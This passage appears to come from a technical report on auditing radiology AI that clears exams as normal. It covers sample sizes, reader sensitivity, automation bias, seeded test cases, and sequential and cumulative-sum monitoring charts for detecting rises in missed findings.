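A stricter rule flags fewer exams. Fang and colleagues calculated what would happen if radiologists reviewed a negative result only when all five networks disagreed with it. When 5% of patients had a bleed, radiologists would have reviewed 1.4% of cases unnecessarily and accuracy would have risen by 0.41%, which the team considered a poor trade-off. That view is reasonable for a tool that interrupts radiologists at work, but three or four unnecessary re-reads for each error found would be a very good result for an audit.

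Another Stanford team uses embeddings, a neural network's numerical summaries of images, to measure how far each scan lies from scans that the commercial product correctly called negative. Carey previewed the results in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, before a conference talk in December 2025. The product had missed 206 of 567 bleeds. Flagging the more distant scans raised sensitivity from 64% to 75%, or to 81% at a looser setting, catching about a third to a half of the misses. False positives rose moderately.

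### Do two algorithms share blind spots?

The product's misses overlapped somewhat with those of the five Stanford networks. All five networks missed 117 (22%) of the 532 bleeds that the product missed. If each network had independently missed 40% of bleeds, as the product did, all five would have missed only about 1% of those 532. Even if each had missed 60%, the figure would be 8%. Most of the errors they shared involved very small bleeds or features that looked much like a bleed.

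Some images are hard to interpret, and different developers may train their products on the same public datasets or build them on the same general-purpose model. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) warns that such a model can lose information about small lesions while performing well on diseases that change the whole chest. Two products built on it could miss the same nodule, and so might a monitor that measures distances between embeddings.

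The overlap could also be greater for some patients. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) that the five-network monitor performed differently by sex, age and race, probably because some groups were under-represented in the training data. If the clearing software was trained on similar data, the monitor may be weakest for the same patients as the software.

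A change of scanner is also a problem, because both algorithms receive the altered image. Kottler (2024), in *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology*, lists this kind of monitoring as scalable and independent of reports, but cautions that it may not detect drift unless the models are retrained. A radiologist may be a more independent check here. In Scotland, the upgrade that tripled the AI's recall rate had little effect on the human reader.

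A hospital can measure how often both algorithms fail on familiar problems by running the second algorithm on the first one's misses that radiologists found while they still read every exam. This will not show whether both will fail on a new problem.

Suppose that, in the three-band example, the second algorithm flags 1% of the normal exams in the lowest band and half of the misses, including half of the 100 new ones. Radiologists re-read all of the roughly 650 flagged exams, then use the rest of the band's 3,100 re-reads on a random sample of the others. They can expect to find 52 of the new misses, ten times as many as with Neyman's rule alone. If the second algorithm has the same blind spot and flags none of the new misses, they can still expect to find about four, all from the random sample.

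## What if the auditing radiologist also misses the finding?

If the auditing radiologist spots only 70% of the misses in the sample, the hospital needs about 43% more re-reads to detect the same rise. False positives are a bigger problem. In the chest example, a radiologist who wrongly flags 3% of normal exams produces about 30 false positives for every miss, so the hospital has to confirm each flagged exam before counting it. Reader sensitivity is also hard to estimate, because radiologists overlook more when disease is rare, and perhaps also when they know that software has already cleared the exam.

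### Why the raw count of flagged exams is no use

Let p be the miss rate, s the share of misses that the auditing radiologist flags, and e the share of other exams that the radiologist flags by mistake. The share of re-read exams that end up flagged is

flagged share = s × p + e × (1 − p)

The table applies this to the chest audit of 9,060 re-reads, with s at 70% and e at 3%:

| | At baseline | After misses double |
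|---|---|---|
| Misses in the sample | 9 | 18 |
| Misses flagged | 6 | 13 |
| Normal exams flagged | 272 | 271 |
| All flagged exams | 278 | 284 |

If misses doubled, the number of flagged exams would rise by six, but it typically varies by about 16 through chance alone. It would also rise by six if the radiologist became slightly more cautious and e went from 3% to 3.07%. To detect a doubling of misses from the flagged exams alone, the hospital would need about 410,000 re-reads, even if it knew e exactly.

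The 3% figure is plausible. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites disagreement rates of 1–3% among radiologists reading a mix of cases similar to daily practice. Not all disagreements are false positives, but even an e of 1% would produce ten false positives per miss.

The standard correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It solves the equation above for p:

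p = (flagged share − e) / (s − e)

With 278 flagged exams in 9,060, this gives (0.0307 − 0.03) / 0.67, or about 1 per 1,000, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If chance produced 262 flagged exams instead, the estimate would be −1.6 per 1,000, and with 294 it would be 3.7. At baseline, the estimate would be negative in about a third of audits. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the method often gives negative estimates, and they object that it treats the test's accuracy as known.

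Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a variance formula that allows for uncertainty in s and e. Their example is a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the validation study included only 32 people known to be negative.

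An audit would need far more. If a hospital estimated e from 1,000 exams known to be normal, the uncertainty in e alone would give the corrected miss rate a standard error of 8 per 1,000, eight times the chest baseline. Reducing that error to half the baseline would take about 260,000 known normal exams. Better interval methods do not solve this. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common methods assume that sensitivity and specificity are known, while Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in them but performs poorly.

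### Confirming the flagged exams

Ruling out false positives through further review and testing is much easier than estimating their number and subtracting it from the total. Among the exams that AI tagged as normal in PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues counted about 300 consensus conferences, 68 recalls and fewer than four biopsies for each cancer found.

A second radiologist can do the first stage of this filtering but usually not all of it. If a second reader also wrongly flagged 3% of normal exams, independently of the first, about 8 of the 272 false positives in the chest audit would remain, more than the 6 real misses the first reader found. In practice more would remain, because an image that misleads one radiologist is likely to mislead another. A suspected nodule therefore needs a CT scan, and a suspected breast cancer needs a biopsy. If no test can confirm or rule out the finding, the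 hospital may have to wait for follow-up images.

*Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage audit at the HLH Imaging Group, which reports about 85% of the CT scans in England's lung cancer screening programme. A second radiologist re-reads a random 5% of negative reports and grades each one. Any report graded below "satisfactory" goes to a panel of experienced readers, who see neither the second radiologist's opinion nor one another's. If the panel agrees that the finding still needs action, HLH informs the screening site.

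Each stage of the audit can also discard real misses. If the first reader flags 70% of them and the second upholds 90% of those, the audit finds only 63%. So s should be the sensitivity of the whole process, from the first look to the final diagnosis.

### How reader sensitivity changes the sample size

Once false positives are removed, the expected rate of confirmed misses is s × p, so dividing the confirmed rate by s gives the true miss rate, p. The alarm for a doubling stays at 15 misses, but the sample must now be large enough for auditors to find an average of 9.06 misses at baseline. With a sensitivity of 70%, the chest audit grows from 9,060 re-reads to about 12,900 and the breast audit from 53,300 to about 76,100. If a hospital kept the chest audit at 9,060 re-reads and the alarm at 15, its power to detect a doubling would fall from 80% to 29%.

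Whether the breast audit needs this increase depends on who re-reads the exams. PRAIM's baseline includes only cancers that radiologists found, so it already reflects the sensitivity of double reading with a consensus conference. Auditors who match that sensitivity need 53,300 re-reads. A single auditor who finds 70% of the cancers PRAIM's radiologists would have found needs 76,100.

A hospital that measures its own baseline with the same readers and the same procedure can leave the auditors' sensitivity, s, out of the alarm calculation as long as s stays constant. If s changes, the hospital may blame the software for a change in its readers. Suppose the hospital has planned 12,900 chest re-reads for auditors with 70% sensitivity, and a new team takes over. If the new team's sensitivity is 90%, the chance of a false alarm rises from 4% to about 20%. If it is only 50%, the chance of detecting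 a real doubling in the software's misses falls to about 32%. If the software's misses double while the auditors' sensitivity halves, the expected number of misses found in the audit does not change.

Hospitals should therefore record who read each exam and avoid replacing the whole team at once. They can also have a new auditor re-read a batch that includes known misses from the baseline period, to compare the new auditor directly with the old team.

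### Is the auditor weaker than the software?

The 2023 Danish study of ChestLink raises the possibility that the software is better at detecting abnormal X-rays than the radiologists checking it. Plesner and colleagues found that the hospitals' radiology reports identified 779 of 1,078 abnormal X-rays (72.3%), compared with 99.1% for the AI. To decide which X-rays were abnormal, two thoracic radiologists classified each one without seeing the AI's result, and a third resolved disagreements (RSNA, *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays*, 2023).

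This standard was much stricter than ordinary reporting. It counted findings that a radiologist may see and reasonably leave out of a report, such as an extra rib in the neck or small bony spurs on the spine. The second Danish study did not count predefined unremarkable findings of this kind, and the reports identified 87.2% of the remaining abnormal X-rays.

The AI also achieved its 99.1% by not clearing 72% of the normal X-rays, a rate no department would tolerate from a radiologist. In the second study, with the AI's threshold set to match the reports' sensitivity, the AI made more critical misses than the reports did (2.2% against 1.1%), according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. The radiologist who graded the errors did not know whether the AI or the report had made them. The comparison supports using the AI as a cautious filter but does not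 show that it reads X-rays better than a radiologist.

An auditor needs to recognise abnormalities in the exams that the AI cleared, and neither 72.3% nor 87.2% measures this. Of the ten abnormal X-rays that ChestLink would have cleared, the hospital had also reported at least five as normal. Four of these showed trivial findings, and the fifth was the study's only critical miss, a subtle pneumonia that also appeared on a CT scan. Ten cases are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that an auditor will do worse on the AI's misses than on abnormal X-rays in general. The reference radiologists did recognise all ten, so specialists who read carefully can find at least some of what routine reporting overlooks. The study's figures don't include any abnormalities that the reference radiologists also missed.

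### People miss more when disease is rare

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. Searchers who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to require stronger evidence before reporting a target.

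Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital practice's normal screening workload. This raised the share of exams with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each inserted case was read by one of 14 participating radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

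The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and an average of 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. If radiologists in the laboratory had only become more willing to flag cases, the standard model of such decisions predicts that their false positive rate would have risen to about 42%. It rose much less, so they may also have read more carefully because they knew it was a test. The miss rate in the clinic was based on 50 cancers, so the true rate could have been from about 19% to 44%.

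Evans and colleagues also discuss contrary laboratory work by Gur and colleagues, who found that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well readers separate diseased from healthy exams across all thresholds. A later analysis of the same data found a shift in readers' confidence. The results are compatible if low prevalence changes readers' threshold for calling an exam abnormal more than it changes their ability to separate diseased from healthy exams. Auditors with a higher threshold would still find fewer of the AI's misses.

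The closest thing to a replication is a Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). It used 758 old screening mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In ordinary screening, double reading had caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. When three study radiologists double-read the same images in this half-cancer set, they caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. They were not the original readers and had no earlier images for comparison, which could account for some of the change.

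Misses are rarer in an audit than the target findings were in any of these experiments. Prevalence at the clinic in Boston was about 1%, ten times the baseline share of misses in the chest example and nearly sixty times that in the breast example. Sampling by AI score under Neyman's rule raises the share in the chest example only from 1 to 2.3 per 1,000. A planning figure of 70% may therefore be optimistic for a radiologist working through a long list of cleared exams.

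### Knowing the AI's verdict

A radiologist who opens a folder of AI-cleared exams knows that the software called every one of them normal. PRAIM offers a rough test of whether this matters, because the "normal" tag was visible in Vara's viewer but not in the radiologists' usual software:

| Exams tagged normal | Tag visible to at least one reader | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
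| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

When the tag was visible, radiologists found cancer at little more than half the rate they did when it was not. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The groups were not randomised, and "hidden" is not quite accurate because radiologists could see the tag in the worklist of Vara's viewer before they decided which software to use. A radiologist who noticed a problem in a tagged exam might have switched to the usual software, which had better tools for suspicious cases, and the cancer would then have counted in the hidden group. In the visible group, often only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer.

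The conference rates are another reason to treat PRAIM as weak evidence that the tag caused anyone to miss a cancer. If the tag had made radiologists complacent, they should have sent fewer tagged exams to conference, but they sent slightly more. The gap appears only at biopsy, which suggests that the women in the two groups differed, or that radiologists flagged exams equally often but chose the wrong ones.

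Controlled experiments give stronger reasons for concern. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half with lung cancer, first without AI and later with fake AI results. For four of the cancers, the fake result was "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these without AI, 33.0% when they believed the hospital would keep the AI result on file, and 26.7% when they believed it would delete it. In a third version, which also drew a box around suspicious areas on other images, they missed 20.7%. With only five radiologists and four cancers, the exact percentages mean little, but the miss rate was higher in all three AI versions than without AI.

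Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The simulated AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, far more often than clearing software would be.

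Real AI output has a similar effect. When the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study reread their list with Lunit's software, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had found without it. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, although they recalled far fewer healthy women.

An audit most resembles a setting where the computer gives a verdict on every image. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), students searched mammograms for simulated cancers. They relied on the computer more when it labelled every image as cancer or no cancer than when it only issued warnings.

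By contrast, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from AI than from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. But the AI in that study had low specificity, so many of its wrong opinions were probably false alarms. Radiologists may be better at dismissing these than at doubting a "normal" result.

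### Hiding the audit from the auditor

It is better to mix the sampled exams into an ordinary worklist, among those the software has sent to radiologists, than to only hide the AI score. An auditor who knows that every exam on the list was cleared still knows the AI's result. Nash and colleagues also suggest a mixed list, but because radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

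Mixing also makes cancer more common on the list the auditor reads. In PRAIM, radiologists found 14 cancers per 1,000 exams not tagged normal. If one exam in ten on such a worklist came from the audit, the list would contain about 13 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 0.17 in a list of cleared exams alone. Auditors should then miss cancers at their ordinary rate, which was still 30% in Evans and colleagues' clinic.

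If the software marks suspicious areas on all the other exams, the radiologist can tell which ones are audits because they have no marks. Staff can hide the marks until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, as Vara's viewer already does with its alerts for highly suspicious exams. They should also draw the sample before the normal report goes out, so that an existing report does not reveal that an exam is being audited.

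HLH's scheme in lung screening lacks this protection at the first stage. Babar and colleagues call it blinded double reading, but the second radiologist sees the original report and its triage category. This is useful for teaching, one of the scheme's aims, but the second radiologist probably finds fewer errors as a result.

### How many seeded cases?

Blinding may improve reader sensitivity but does not measure it. A hospital can measure it by adding seeded cases, which are exams with known findings that the auditor believes are ordinary clinical exams. Evans and colleagues proposed using their own method for routine quality checks. They gave each seeded case a fictitious name, requisition number and date of birth, keeping only the true year of birth, and blocked the case from official reporting. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report,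 and none reported recognising one before then.

Suppose auditors find 70% of the seeded cases, and confirm misses in the real exams at a rate of 0.7 per 1,000. The number of seeded cases determines how precisely the hospital can correct that rate:

| Seeded cases | 95% range for reader sensitivity | Corrected misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50–90% | 0.8–1.4 |
| 50 | 57–83% | 0.8–1.2 |
| 100 | 61–79% | 0.9–1.1 |
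| 200 | 64–76% | 0.9–1.1 |

About 100 seeded cases is a sensible target. With that many, the small number of real misses causes much more uncertainty than the estimate of reader sensitivity does. Nine confirmed misses in 12,900 re-reads are compatible with a corrected rate of 0.5 to 1.9 per 1,000 even if reader sensitivity is known exactly, so adding seeded cases hardly narrows that range. A hospital that wants to detect a change in its readers needs roughly 120 seeded cases in each period to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in sensitivity from 70% to 85%. These numbers apply to the team as a whole. Divided among 14 auditors, 100 seeded cases come to about seven each, far too few to judge an individual.

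The choice of cases matters as much as the number. Edwards and colleagues stress that estimates of sensitivity must carry over from the validation data to the main study. Seeding the audit with obvious cancers would overstate how well auditors find the cancers that the AI misses. The best cases to seed are exams that the AI would have cleared but in which radiologists found disease while they were still reading every exam. PRAIM produced only 45 of these at 12 sites, so hospitals would have to share them or get them from the manufacturer. Even these cases are somewhat too easy, since a radiologist has already found the disease in each. Adding interval cancers that reviewers judged visible on the earlier mammogram would make the test more realistic.

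Seeding also makes findings less rare, which may keep auditors more alert. Adding 100 cases to the chest audit raises the share of exams with a finding from 1 to about 9 per 1,000. The measured sensitivity is still valid for the real misses in the same list, but a hospital that later stops seeding cannot assume that its auditors' sensitivity will stay the same.

### One reader or two?

If two auditors each find 70% of misses and their errors are independent, together they find 91%. In practice their errors will overlap to some extent, so the real figure will be lower. Evans and colleagues' results are still encouraging, because other radiologists later found every cancer that the clinic had missed.

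A second reader is usually a poor use of time when the aim is to detect a rise. Even if the two readers' errors were independent, double reading the chest audit would require about 10,000 exams, or 20,000 readings, compared with 12,900 readings with one reader per exam. Two readers make more sense at a small site that has run out of cleared exams to sample, or when the main aim is to find the affected patients.

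## How should an audit run month after month?

A hospital that re-reads exams all year should add up the results on a cumulative sum chart instead of repeating a fixed test every month. In the chest example, with 1,000 re-reads a month, the chart detects a doubling of misses after about five months on average and raises a false alarm about once in four years. A hospital that needs a single answer, perhaps before renewing a contract, can use Wald's sequential test, which takes 40% to 50% fewer re-reads on average than the fixed design.

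### Twelve looks a year

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. If the hospital draws a new sample and tests it every month for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Testing the running total each month is less harmful because successive totals share most of their data. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) tabulates the effect for clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes. Repeated 5% tests give a false alarm 14% of the time with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, so twelve looks give about 20%. The rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. For the chest audit, with 9,060 re-reads spread over twelve months, an exact calculation gives about 14%. This is lower because the alarm threshold must be a whole number of misses, which keeps the false alarm rate of each monthly test somewhat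 below 5%.

Trial statisticians correct for repeated testing by planning a fixed number of looks and making each test stricter. This doesn't suit a hospital audit, which has no planned last look. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes limiting the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, and uses simulation to set the alarm threshold. A hospital board can judge a limit such as "at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year" more easily than a significance level.

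### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential test, which manufacturers used for quality control in the Second World War, compares two explanations of the data after every observation. For the audit, these are that the miss rate is still at its baseline p₀ and that it has doubled. If radiologists have found x misses in n re-reads, the Poisson probability of that result under a doubling, divided by its probability at baseline, is

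likelihood ratio = 2ˣ × e^(−np₀)

Each miss doubles the ratio. In the chest example, every 693 re-reads without a miss halve it.

The hospital raises an alarm when the ratio reaches power divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.80/0.05 = 16. Any result that gets there is at least 16 times likelier after a doubling than at baseline, so if alarms follow 80% of doublings, they can follow at most 5% of baseline audits. The audit ends with an all-clear when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. Taking logarithms turns the limits into two parallel lines:

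- alarm if x ≥ 4 + n/693
- all-clear if x ≤ n/693 − 2.25

The earliest possible alarm is a fifth miss within the first 693 re-reads. If radiologists find nothing, the audit ends after about 1,560.

The average length of an audit is the average total change in the logarithm of the ratio divided by its average change per re-read. If the rate has doubled, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.002 × ln 2 − 0.001 = 0.000386 per re-read. It ends at ln 16 = 2.77 in 80% of audits and at ln 0.21 = −1.56 in the rest, an average of 1.91, so the average audit takes about 4,900 re-reads. The same calculation gives about 4,400 at the baseline rate.

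Those figures are Wald's approximations, which are slightly too low because they assume that the ratio stops exactly at its limit, whereas the last miss usually carries it past 16. An exact calculation gives an average of 5,400 re-reads if misses have doubled and 4,500 if they have not, with a false alarm rate of 4.0% and power of 79.8%. The fixed design needs 9,060 re-reads. In breast screening, the averages are about 32,000 and 26,000, compared with 53,300 for the fixed design.

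An individual audit can run much longer than the average, particularly if the truth lies between the two explanations. In the worst case, a 44% rise in the miss rate, the chest audit would end after about 6,800 re-reads on average, though some audits would pass 9,060. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* is therefore too pessimistic for this audit when it describes the test as bound to continue indefinitely if the truth lies in between. It suggests that such long runs may be why the test never became common in clinical trials.

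### The cumulative sum chart

Wald's test answers one question and then ends. It is a poor fit for a fault that starts in the second year, because by then the audit has already given its all-clear. E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. It works like Wald's test without the all-clear, starting again from zero whenever the evidence favours the baseline:

new value = the larger of 0 and (old value + misses − allowance)

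The allowance lies between the number of misses expected at baseline and the number expected after the rise. In the chest example, the best allowance for detecting a doubling is one miss per 693 re-reads, which is the slope of Wald's lines.

Suppose a hospital clears 5,000 chest X-rays a month and radiologists re-read 1,000 of them at random. They should find one miss a month at baseline and two after a doubling, and the allowance is 1.44 a month. In this invented series, the true rate doubles at the start of month 6 and the alarm limit is 4:

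| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chart | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0 | 1.56 | 2.12 | 1.68 | 3.24 | 4.80 |

The alarm comes at the end of month 10, although no single month looks alarming. A rule requiring four misses in a single month would not have raised an alarm. That rule gives a false alarm every 53 months on average, the same as the chart, but takes an average of seven months to detect a doubling.

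A higher limit reduces false alarms and delays real ones. These figures are for a chart that staff update after every re-read:

| Alarm limit | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 months | about 40% | 3.7 months |
| 4 | 53 months | about 20% | 5.3 months |
| 5 | 116 months | about 10% | 7.1 months |
| 6 | 245 months | about 5% | 8.8 months |

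Raising the limit by one point roughly doubles the time between false alarms but adds less than two months to detection. A limit of 4 or 5 seems reasonable for most hospitals. Updating the chart only once a month lengthens both times somewhat. The detection times assume that the chart stands at zero when the rise begins, which is the slowest case. Larger failures show up much sooner, and with the limit at 4, a tenfold rise would take about 500 re-reads, or two weeks, to detect.

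If auditors find only 70% of misses and the hospital lowers its allowance to match, all these times grow by 43%. Breast screening needs far more re-reads. A programme that re-read 5,000 cleared mammograms a month would detect a doubling after about six months. The median unit in PRAIM would take more than two years, even if it re-read every exam it could have cleared.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

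The chart's false alarm figures are accurate only if the baseline is exactly right and every exam is equally likely to be a miss. Statisticians who audit elections have developed methods that rely on weaker assumptions and let the auditor check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to audit elections. The 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every ballot, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. Officials draw ballots at random and stop once the whole interval for the winner's share lies above one half. If that never happens, they count every ballot by hand.

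Betting is one way to build such a sequence. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against a proposed miss rate, such as the baseline. If that rate is true, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. In the chest example, a suitable bet doubles the money at each miss and loses about 0.1% of it at each normal exam. The gambler's money then equals Wald's likelihood ratio, but the alarm is set at 20 instead of 16 and there is no all-clear.

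An audit that gives up the all-clear needs more re-reads. If misses have doubled before the audit starts, an alarm takes about 8,400 re-reads on average, and reaching 80% power takes roughly 12,000, a third more than the fixed design. The method does even worse when the fault appears later. After a year at baseline, the gambler would typically have about 2.5% of the original stake left, and an alarm would take about 18 months.

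*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses detectors that restart the bet whenever the money falls below the original stake, which makes them a form of cumulative sum chart. They guarantee that the average number of updates before a false alarm is at least the alarm level. With monthly updates, guaranteeing an average of at least 53 months before a false alarm requires an alarm level of 53 units, equivalent to a chart limit of 5.7 instead of 4. Detection would then take more than eight months instead of about five. The guarantee is useful in a dispute with a manufacturer, but for routine monitoring a hospital can detect problems faster by calculating or simulating the limit.

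### Unequal sampling

Election and financial auditors rarely have a simple random sample. Counties may draw ballots separately, and *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) combines tests across strata to handle this. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain. Financial auditors use the same design when they sample accounts in proportion to their dollar value.

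In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) use AI scores to guide which transactions to check. The gambler bets on each finding multiplied by its sampling weight, so the guarantee holds even if the scores are wrong. In simulations where the scores were within 10% of the truth, sampling by score reduced the number of transactions to check. They warn that it can give very wide intervals when the scores' accuracy is unknown. They prefer to use doubtful scores only to adjust the estimate, and their method learns to ignore scores unrelated to the errors.

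The largest sampling weight causes the trouble, most clearly when a hospital wants to show that its miss rate is low. The gambler wins a little on each normal exam and loses on each miss in proportion to its weight, so each bet must be small enough that the gambler could cover a miss with the largest weight. To rule out a rate of 2 per 1,000 in the chest example, a uniform sample with no misses needs at least 1,500 re-reads. In the three-band example, Neyman's split gives exams in the lowest band 1.9 times the uniform weight, which raises the minimum to 2,900. The 60%, 30%, 10% split gives them six times the uniform weight, which raises the minimum to 9,000. Mixing Neyman's split half and half with a uniform sample lowers its minimum to 2,000, which is another reason to keep part of the sample random.

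A hospital should also not seek a separate guarantee for each score band unless it will use those guarantees. Hait (2026) calculates in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that adding up separate confidence sequences for equally weighted groups multiplies the number of observations by at least roughly the number of groups, so three such bands would need at least about three times as many re-reads. Hait notes that Spertus, Sridhar and Stark found sharper ways to combine strata in 2024, but pooling the weighted results is simpler for a single overall miss rate.

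### Monitoring medical AI with few labels

Hospitals have been slow to adopt any of these methods. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan. They want hospitals to frame monitoring as hypothesis tests with known error rates. One test checks whether performance has fallen from its starting level by more than an agreed margin, and another checks whether it is below a fixed minimum. An audit of cleared exams needs both, since a series of small declines could each stay within the margin. Their position paper lists the shortage of confirmed diagnoses and the detection of gradual decline as open problems.

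Few studies have measured how long an alarm takes to detect a shift. *KAISEN* (2026) tested an alarm on models that predict clinical risk, introducing an artificial shift in each of 48 runs. At its reference setting, the alarm detected 40 of the shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, but it also raised 27 false alarms. The average excludes the eight shifts that the alarm missed, so it makes the alarm look faster than it was. *KAISEN* recommends no default limit, because each hospital has to choose a tolerable false alarm rate and calibrate the alarm on its own patients.

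Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested cumulative sum charts on chest X-ray software without using diagnoses. They ran two commercial products on 898 old X-rays from one British site and charted how often each product reported each finding, adjusting for age and sex. The charts were set to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report a finding. They signalled four changes, including a rise in reports of a mediastinal mass. Some of these signals may be chance, because each chart had its own 5% false alarm rate and the team did not correct for running so many.

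This design needs no re-reading but, like the signals that Vara's ATMON tracks, it would barely register a doubling of misses. In the chest example, a doubling changes the share of cleared X-rays by about one in a thousand. The study's platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the team lost the results from its second site before extracting them. An audit that may need to trace misses back a year has to keep its records much longer.

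Cao studies how to use changes in a model's inputs without mistaking them for evidence of harm. In his tests on US census data, the inputs to an income model trained on California changed in similar ways in Washington, DC, and South Dakota, but its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. He therefore uses a change in inputs only to trigger more labelling, and bases the alarm on the labels. Because a harmless change can make the system request nearly every label, a hospital that adopts the idea should cap the extra re-reads.

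Cao also proves that when labels are rationed, the wait for the next label adds to the time needed to collect evidence. For an audit, this favours re-reading a few dozen exams every working day over re-reading a batch of 3,000 each quarter, because a quarterly batch could leave a new fault unexamined for three months.

Confirming a miss takes time too. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm that went off soon after performance fell when true outcomes were available immediately, but never went off within the simulated period when they arrived a month late. Weeks spent waiting for a CT scan or biopsy add to the detection times in the table above. A hospital can get an earlier warning by keeping a second, provisional chart of suspected misses, provided it sets that chart's limit from the usual number of suspected misses.

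### After an update or a new scanner

A software update is an obvious time to audit more closely. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a program that measures lung nodules on CT. When staff ran the old and new versions on the same scans, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the size measurements differed enough that follow-up could have changed.

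A hospital can make the same comparison before a new version of the AI clears any exams. Staff run the old and new versions on several months of stored exams and list those that only the new version would clear. The old version had already sent these exams to radiologists, whose reports show at once whether the new version would miss anything. Staff can't make this comparison for a new scanner unless some patients have images from both machines.

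After the new version goes live, the hospital can do more of the year's re-reads early. If it re-reads all 5,000 cleared X-rays in the first month, the chart should detect a doubling in just over a month instead of five. To stay within 12,000 re-reads a year, the hospital would then have to limit re-reads to about 640 in each of the other months, and a fault that began in one of those months would take over eight months to detect. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the software has one major update a year, but not if it changes every quarter.

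Staff can also restart the chart at 2 instead of 0 after an update, which requires no extra re-reads. If a doubling is present from the start, the average time to detect it falls from 5.3 months to 3.7. False alarms also come slightly sooner, after an average of 47 months instead of 53.

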